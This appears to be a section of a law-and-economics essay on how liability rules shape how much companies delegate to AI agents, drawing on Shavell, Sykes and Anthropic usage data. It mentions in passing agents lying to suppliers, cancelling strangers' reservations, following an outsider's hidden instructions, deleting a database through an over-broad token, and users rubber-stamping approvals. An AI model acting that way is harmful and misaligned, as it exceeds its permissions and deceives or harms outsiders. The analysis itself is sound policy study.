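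James White argues that empirical data show no increase in judgment-proofing techniques, according to Schwarcz's *The Inherent Irrationality of Judgment Proofing*. White was answering Lynn LoPucki's broader claim that corporate liability as a whole might one day stop working, so his argument doesn't refute a finding about carcinogens in the 1970s.

Liability can even favor large firms. In the model that van 't Veld and colleagues use, this happens if doubling a firm's size at least halves its accident rate per unit of output, with the same safety spending per unit. A developer might come close, since one fix can reach all its customers, but a wholesaler that ran twice as many AI agents would probably have more accidents.

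The carcinogen study is only a partial guide to AI agents. Cancers can take decades to appear, by which time a small employer may have closed, but the buyer in Act C would notice its missing reservation within days. A company is also unlikely to restructure over $30,000. But moving a purchasing agent into a subsidiary takes some paperwork and new logins, which is much easier than moving a chemical process. Companies are probably most tempted to do this when their AI agents could cause very large losses to strangers, for example by trading securities or testing software for ways to break into other systems.

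### The nearest human

Blame can also fall on a person who had little control over what went wrong. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

Elish bases this on case studies of accidents and the news coverage that followed. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, but early headlines blamed human error. After an Air France jet crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, which caused the autopilot to disconnect, and Airbus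 had already begun replacing those sensors on other planes.

In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The local police chief suspected that Uber wasn't at fault and didn't rule out charges against the backup driver. Federal investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognize the pedestrian, and that the car's built-in safety features didn't work while Uber's system was driving.

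The pattern isn't universal. Elish notes that when the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the blame went mostly to the manufacturer. The operators had no way of knowing about the malfunction, and months of inquiries had taken place before the accidents became widely known.

The purchasing manager who approves an AI agent's requests is in a similar position to the pilots. Most requests are fine, the manager becomes less attentive over the weeks, and then one request is a mistake. But Elish wrote about public blame, not legal liability, and chose cases to explain an idea rather than to measure how often it occurs. Claimants usually prefer to sue a defendant with money. If the manager's careless click cost the buyer $30,000, the manager might be fired, but the wholesaler would normally have to pay.

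Elish's idea applies better to individuals who use AI agents for themselves. When Sebastian Heyneman's AI agent agreed to the sponsorship in Davos, he had to deal with the organizers. An individual like him is both the nearest human and the developer's customer, so the public blames the same person the responsibility clause holds responsible. Approval requests can make this worse, since each approval is evidence that the user accepted that step. A court could limit this by considering, as Elish does for the Therac-25, whether the person had any real way to notice the problem. An approval screen that showed the price of an order but not its cancellation terms would then be weak evidence that the user had accepted those terms.

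## Whether the rules lead deployers to delegate less

Liability caps, AI exclusions and thinly funded subsidiaries all reduce how much of the harm a deployer expects to pay for. A small model suggests that deployers delegate more when their share of the harm falls below certain points and less when it rises above them. Changes between those points affect who bears the loss but not how much anyone delegates.

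### Three levels of delegation

Suppose the wholesaler can set up its purchasing agent in three ways. Under narrow delegation, the software drafts orders and a manager approves each one. Under medium delegation, it places orders by itself with approved suppliers but cannot access other buyers' reservations. Under wide delegation, it negotiates with anyone, signs contracts of any length and can use every function of the suppliers' portals.

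The figures below are invented and are in thousands of dollars a year. Harm is the average yearly loss to anyone outside the company, including suppliers and other buyers.

| Delegation | Deployer's gain | Expected harm to outsiders | Net benefit to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Medium | 160 | 40 | 120 |
| Wide | 190 | 90 | 100 |

Medium delegation is best for society. Moving from narrow to medium adds 60 in gains and 30 in harm, but moving from medium to wide adds only 30 in gains and 50 in harm.

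The deployer cares about its own gain, less whatever it has to pay for the harm. If *k* is the share of the harm that it pays for, it compares these amounts:

- narrow: 100 − 10*k*
- medium: 160 − 40*k*
- wide: 190 − 90*k*

Medium beats wide when 50*k* is more than 30, which means *k* is above 0.6. Narrow beats medium when 30*k* is more than 60, which means *k* is above 2. The deployer therefore chooses wide if it expects to pay for less than 60% of the harm, narrow if it expects to pay more than twice the harm, and medium in between. *k* can exceed 1 if a court awards punitive damages, or if legal fees and lost customers add enough to the deployer's costs.

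Suppose *k* falls from 1 to 0.7. The deployer stays at medium, and outsiders bear 12 of the 40 in harm. If *k* falls further to 0.5, the deployer switches to wide, the harm rises from 40 to 90, and outsiders bear 45 of it. A real deployer has more than three options, so its behavior would probably change more gradually, but a product with three permission settings could produce similar jumps.

The model also assumes that the deployer receives all the benefits of delegation. Herbosch thinks AI poses distinct problems for liability law when many of its benefits go to other people. If wide delegation also saved the wholesaler's customers 30 that the wholesaler couldn't charge them for, it would be worth 130 in total and would be the best choice for society. But a deployer that paid for all the harm would still choose medium delegation.

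### Prohibitions on paper

A deployer that pays for all the harm chooses medium delegation and keeps 120. Now suppose courts accept the defense that an AI agent was acting outside its scope whenever the deployer's written instructions prohibited the act. The deployer adds a paragraph forbidding false statements, long contracts and interference with other buyers. Writing it costs 1 and leaves the permissions wide. Assume for now that it has no effect on what the software does, but that the defense succeeds often enough to cut *k* from 1 to 0.5. With wide delegation, the deployer keeps

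190 − (0.5 × 90) − 1 = 144.

That is 24 more than it would keep by actually narrowing the permissions. Outsiders bear 45 in losses that they would otherwise have recovered or never suffered, and the net benefit to everyone falls from 120 to 99. If the deployer combined the paragraph with medium delegation, it would keep only 139.

For this reason, a scope defense arguably rewards limits that exist only on paper. Courts already accept a version of this argument when human employees disobey instructions.

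The assumption that the paragraph has no effect may be too harsh, since a model processes its prompt and may follow it. If the paragraph reduced the harm from wide delegation to below 69, wide delegation would be better for society than medium delegation. But a deployer that pays for all the harm would write such a paragraph even if it provided no legal defense, because it costs 1 and saves more than 20.

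The paper-limits argument fails if courts look at what the software was able to do instead of at the wording. If the wholesaler forbade cancellations but left the software able to cancel, a court can say that the wholesaler could have stopped the act and didn't. Then *k* stays at 1, the paragraph is a waste of money, and wide delegation leaves the deployer only 99.

Courts would sometimes get this wrong, but the model's result holds unless they do so fairly often. Starting from *k* = 1, the paper defense would have to succeed in more than 40% of cases before the deployer chose wide delegation. If it succeeded less often, the deployer would stay at medium and write the paragraph to save money, which would shift some losses to outsiders without increasing total losses.

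The margin is much smaller if outsiders already fail to recover some of their losses, for example because small claims aren't worth the cost of a lawsuit. If *k* starts at 0.7, the defense has to succeed only about 14% of the time to make the deployer delegate widely.

### What each doctrine rewards

The doctrines differ in how a deployer can most cheaply reduce what it owes, and only some of those methods also reduce the harm.

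| Rule | Cheapest way to owe less | Effect on the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Actual authority | Narrower words in the prompt | None, unless the software follows them |
| Apparent authority | Limits that the other side knows about | Falls for people who deal with the deployer |
| Attribution of contracts, with relief for mistake | Spending caps and agreed confirmation steps | Falls |
| Ratification | Not learning what the software signed | None, or it rises |
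| Scope of employment, if courts extend it to software | Fewer tasks and narrower permissions | Falls |
| Negligence | Precautions that a court can see | Falls, but the amount of delegation may not |

Actual authority is the easiest for a deployer to manipulate with written limits, because it depends on what the principal told the agent. However, a supplier who loses on actual authority can usually rely on apparent authority instead, and a secret limit in the prompt has no effect there. The written limit helps the deployer mainly when the deployer itself has given the supplier no sign that the agent has authority.

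A published limit is different because it can prevent a loss even if the software's permissions stay as wide as before. If the wholesaler tells its suppliers that the AI agent can't sign contracts longer than a month, a supplier who reads the notice will question a one-year contract before preparing to perform it, which prevents the loss in Act A. The notice doesn't help the buyer in Act C, who had no reason to read it.

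When contract law simply attributes the software's signature to the deployer, instructions in the prompt don't limit the deployer's liability, but a lower spending cap does. The law of mistake mostly protects deployers from obviously absurd orders, so they have the most reason to prevent believable mistakes. That may be sensible, since a supplier can spot an absurd order more easily than the deployer can prevent it.

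Ratification doctrine gives deployers an incentive not to learn what their agents have agreed to, because a manager who never learns a contract's terms can't approve them. This incentive is weak if the contract already binds the deployer. A deployer that stops reading alerts to avoid ratifying contracts also makes a negligence claim against itself much easier to prove.

If courts treated software as an employee, written prohibitions would do little to shield the deployer from liability, because employees who disobey instructions are usually still acting within the scope of employment. Dean Ball's proposal would make it easier for deployers to avoid liability this way, because developers and deployers write the documents that would define the software's scope, and they could narrow that scope without reducing the software's access.

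### Care, and how much to delegate

Under negligence law, courts judge how carefully a company does something but rarely how much of it the company does. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, illustrates the difference with taxis. Careful taxi drivers owe nothing under a negligence rule, so their fares leave out the cost of accidents that happen despite careful driving. Rides are too cheap, people take too many, and more pedestrians get hurt. Under strict liability, drivers pay for those accidents, so fares rise and people take fewer rides.

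For an AI agent, the equivalent of a ride is a delegated task. Suppose reasonable precautions cost $2 per task, and even with them each task causes an average of $3 in harm to outsiders. Under negligence, a careful deployer pays only the $2, so it delegates every task worth more than that to it. Under strict liability, it pays an average of $5 per task and delegates only tasks worth more than $5. The problem with negligence is that the deployer would delegate a task worth $4, which earns it $2 after precautions but costs other people an average of $3.

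Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, writes the same result as an equation. Let *b*(*z*) be the benefit of doing a task *z* times, *x* the cost of proper care each time, *p* the chance of an accident despite that care, and *h* the harm. Society does best if the deployer stops when *b*′(*z*), the benefit of doing the task once more, equals *x* + *ph*. Strict liability leads it to stop there, but under negligence it continues until *b*′(*z*) = *x* because it ignores the expected harm, *ph*.

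The scope of delegation is partly a matter of care and partly a matter of quantity. Shavell explains that negligence fails to control behavior that courts can't observe or whose right level they can't determine, such as how often a driver checks the mirror. An AI agent's permissions are much easier to observe, because the system usually records them, but the right level of delegation is harder to determine. A court can confidently say that a purchasing agent doesn't need the power to cancel other companies' reservations, but it would struggle to say whether the wholesaler should have delegated 60% or 80% of its purchasing.

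Suppose that, in the three-level model, the deployer pays only if a court thinks it delegated too much. If courts treat anything wider than medium as careless, the deployer chooses medium and keeps the full 160, because wide would leave it only 100. If courts refuse to judge the scope of delegation, it chooses wide and keeps 190. If they demand narrow delegation, it still chooses medium and pays for the harm, since 160 − 40 is more than 100. Shavell finds more generally that if the standard is far too strict, people choose to be negligent and take the amount of care that is best.

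Smaller errors by courts can make deployers too cautious. Shavell shows that when courts may misjudge how careful somebody was, people often take more care than they should, because extra care costs less than the risk of being wrongly found negligent. A deployer might therefore require approval for harmless steps only to have evidence of care to show a court.

Strict liability also gives victims less reason to be careful or to avoid risky dealings. If a supplier could recover every loss from an odd order, it would have little reason to phone the wholesaler to check. A defense based on the supplier's carelessness would give it a reason to call, but not a reason to deal with AI agents less often. Shavell proved that no rule based only on the harm and on how careful each side was can get both sides to choose the right amount of activity.

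A supplier who knows that a wholesaler's software is unreliable can charge more or insist on confirmation, which gives the wholesaler some reason to delegate less. The buyer in Act C has no contract with the wholesaler and can do neither, so the argument for strict liability is strongest for strangers like that buyer.

Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that courts should extend strict liability to dangerous activities that are common. The reasoning about taxis seems to support this, since it doesn't depend on taxis being rare. If thousands of careful companies run purchasing agents, the total harm that remains despite their care could exceed the harm from a few companies using explosives.

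Strict liability only works on companies that can pay. Suppose wide delegation carries a 10% chance each year of a $900,000 loss to outsiders, and medium delegation a 10% chance of a $400,000 loss, so the average losses are the same as before. A deployer with $450,000 could pay the smaller judgment in full but only half of the larger one. On average, it would keep $120,000 a year under medium delegation and $190,000 − $45,000 = $145,000 under wide delegation, so it would choose wide delegation.

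This is Shavell's judgment-proof problem, and it affects delegation much as the paper prohibition does, except that the deployer doesn't have to write anything. A negligence rule works better here, provided that courts can judge the scope of delegation. A deployer that delegates at medium scope then owes nothing and keeps 160, which is more than the 145 it would keep by delegating widely.

### A worker that can never pay

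Human employees often can't pay for the harm they cause either. Sykes (1988), in *The Boundaries of Vicarious Liability*, asks when it makes economic sense to hold the employer liable as well. If employees could pay in full and bargain easily with their employers, it would hardly matter who was liable, because wages would adjust. But if employees can't pay and the employer isn't liable, the business looks more profitable than it is and grows too large. Employers may even seek out penniless workers for dangerous jobs. A rule that held only the software liable would give deployers the same advantage every time, since an AI agent owns nothing.

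Sykes also warns that holding the employer liable may make employees less careful, because someone else pays for their mistakes. This can outweigh the benefits when the employer can't watch the work and has no promotion or long-term job to offer. The objection is much weaker for software. Kolt doubts that conventional incentives will work on AI agents at all, so shifting liability to the deployer is unlikely to make them less careful. A deployer can also remove an agent's permission before anything goes wrong, whereas an employer has less control over a delivery driver's habits.

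Sykes argues that an employer's liability should depend largely on whether the business caused the wrong. To test this, he imagines that the business closes and the employee stays unemployed. The business fully caused the wrong if the chance of it then falls to zero, as it does for a mechanic's bad repairs, and didn't cause it if the chance stays the same, as it might for violence at home.

An AI agent does nothing if its deployer switches it off. In that sense, the deployer's business causes almost everything the agent does at work, even when the agent pursues a goal it wrongly learned in training. This is a good economic reason to reject a frolic defense for software.

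Hidden instructions from an outsider are a harder case, because the attacker might have used another company's software to do the same harm. The wholesaler's business would then have caused only part of that harm. Sykes would ideally hold a business liable for only that part, but concedes that courts may be unable to calculate it.

Sykes's reasoning implies that a company should pay for the harm its software does even if its staff would have done more, and also for the harm its staff do. A deployer might want its software compared with the human buyer it would otherwise employ, who also sometimes lies to suppliers, but Sykes rejects this kind of comparison. Suppose a person has a 10% chance of causing $10,000 in harm while unemployed, and a 20% chance while working for either of two stores. Each store adds $1,000 in expected harm by hiring that person. If neither had to pay because the other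 was just as bad, both would hire too many people.

If companies are liable for harm from one way of doing a task but not from another, they will choose whichever is cheaper for them. In Sykes's example, employers who have to pay for accidents on short personal detours during business trips may ban the detours, and employees will then make separate trips and drive more in total. Similarly, a company that bans AI agents for fear of liability might move the work to people or software that cause more harm but bring lower legal costs.

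The ordinary rule on vicarious liability usually doesn't cover independent contractors. Arlen and MacLeod (2005), in *Beyond Master-Servant*, find that this discourages organizations from controlling the people who work for them, even when control would be an efficient way to prevent harm, and encourages them to hire contractors who can't pay damages.

This complicates the idea that courts should look at actual control. Control is relevant when a deployer relies on a prohibition that it never enforced. But if liability *depended* on how much control the deployer exercised, the deployer could escape liability by exercising less. It could switch off approval requests, stop reviewing messages, and outsource its purchasing to a company with few assets. Diamantis's test for treating an algorithm as a company's employee might have this effect, because it requires substantial control. A court can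 avoid most of the problem by asking what the deployer could have controlled, whether or not it did.

In *Torts, Expertise, and Authority*, Arlen and MacLeod model a health insurer that can overrule a doctor's choice of treatment to save money. The doctor decides how much to invest in expertise, and the insurer decides how often to overrule the doctor. Without liability, the insurer may overrule too often, and doctors invest too little in expertise. If the insurer is liable for all negligence, including the doctors', ordinary damages lead doctors to invest the right amount and the insurer to overrule them as often as it should.

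The insurer is somewhat like a deployer, and the doctor is somewhat like a developer. The developer invests in training the model, and the deployer can override the model's judgment with an order such as "get at least 15% off". The paper supports holding the party that gives such orders liable, even though another party supplies the skill. It applies less well to approval requests, because the insurer in the paper's model lowers the quality of treatment whenever it uses its authority, while a manager who reviews a cancellation is more likely to prevent harm than to cause it.

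### How much people delegate now

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports how often users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without any manual approval in interactive sessions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the software more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks experienced users move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible for programming, where users can test the result and often undo it. Such monitoring would be less reassuring if the software canceled reservations, because an interruption after a cancellation would come too late.

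The researchers also took a random sample of 998,481 actions by AI agents that Anthropic's customers had built on its models. About 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000 actions, appeared irreversible. Human involvement was less common on complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest ones (87%).

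These figures probably overstate how closely people supervise AI agents. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic found that Claude often saw human involvement where there was none. But customers may have had safeguards that Anthropic couldn't see. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, and all of them came from one developer's models. The data also don't show whether a deployer had given its agent more access than the task needed. Anthropic cites a 2025 survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues, who found that AI agents in use tend to be simple and supervised by humans.

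Even when people supervise, many of their approvals seem to be a formality. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips those requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate is not alarming by itself.

More worryingly, when 1,053 paid testers in an experiment were each shown a request to run a clearly dangerous command partway through a session, only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic was also arguing for a new default, under which an automated check, rather than the user, reviews actions. But users do scrutinize some decisions, since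 they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval.

These figures don't isolate the effect of liability, because Anthropic didn't compare users who faced different legal rules. Programming is also an odd place to look for that effect. If a coding agent deletes its user's files, the user bears much of the loss whatever the law says, so *k* is already fairly high. Many users skip approvals anyway, perhaps because they expect little harm or find the requests tedious. A deployer whose mistakes mostly hurt strangers has even less reason to put up with the requests.

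A better test would compare the permissions that similar companies grant AI agents before and after a change in the law. California's AB 316 is a poor candidate for such a test because no defendant seems to have won with the defense it removes.

The developer's choice of default may affect delegation more than the user's liability does. Claude Code originally asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings, so some of the increase with experience may reflect people finding the setting they prefer. In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Many users presumably began delegating more, though their liability for mistakes had not changed. A rule that made developers pay for some of the harm might therefore affect delegation more than one aimed only at deployers, at least among users who never open the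 settings.

### Rewarding limits that work

If a deployer pays for all the harm its AI agent causes, the law doesn't need to decide which of the deployer's limits on the agent work, because only those that work save the deployer money. Other liability rules are worth considering mostly for cases in which the deployer wouldn't pay for all the harm, either because victims don't sue or because it doesn't have enough money.

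Mukherjee and Chang (2026) explain in *Operational Agency* that under Roman law a slave, though not a legal person, could manage a *peculium*, a fund or property that the master had set aside. The master was fully liable for any transaction he had ordered. For other transactions related to managing the fund, he was liable only up to its value.

A modern version could make a deployer fully liable for what it told its AI agent to do, and otherwise liable only up to the amount it had entrusted to the agent. This has advantages for contracts. If the wholesaler puts $50,000 in a purchasing account and suppliers can check the balance, both sides know the most that the wholesaler can lose on an order it never wanted. The wholesaler can reduce that exposure only by giving its software less money, which limits what the software can buy.

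The idea works badly for strangers, because an AI agent can do a lot of harm without spending anything. The software in Act C needed only a login to cause a $30,000 loss. A cap can also encourage wider delegation. Suppose the deployer that faces a 10% chance of a $900,000 loss under wide delegation has its liability limited to a fund of $400,000. It then pays an average of $40,000 a year whether it chooses medium or wide delegation, so it chooses wide and keeps $150,000. Without the cap, the deployer would have had a reason to avoid the risk that strangers now bear.

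Lawmakers could fix this by requiring a bigger fund for wider permissions, such as $400,000 for medium delegation and $900,000 for wide. The deployer would then choose medium again. But if tying up money costs 5% a year, the $400,000 fund would cost the deployer $20,000 a year, half the harm it is meant to cover. Insurance would usually be cheaper, if the deployer could find a policy without an AI exclusion.

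A more promising rule might make deployers strictly liable for harm done through access that the task didn't need, and liable only for negligence otherwise. If the task needs only medium delegation, a careful deployer keeps 160 by choosing it. Even a company that could pay only half of a large judgment would keep less by choosing wide delegation. Outsiders would still bear the 40 in harm that medium delegation causes, so the rule offers them less compensation in exchange for a stronger incentive to delegate less.

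Courts would have to decide what access a task needs, which is easy for the cancellation in Act C but hard for many other functions. The rule could also be unfair to a company like PocketOS, which didn't know that its token could delete a database. In that case, it would make more sense to hold liable the company that issued the token without making clear what it could do.

Under any of these rules, a limit should count in the deployer's favor only if the software can't cross it, whatever output it produces. A spending cap enforced by the bank meets that test, and so does a login that can't cancel other people's reservations, but an instruction in the prompt doesn't. A delegation token meets it only if the supplier's system checks the token.

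Approval requests are the hardest to classify. The software can't proceed without approval, but a person who approves 97% of requests may not stop a bad one. If the law gave deployers credit just for having an approval step, many would probably add one and have someone approve requests without reviewing them. A court could instead ask how many requests the approver received and whether the screen showed the term that caused the loss.
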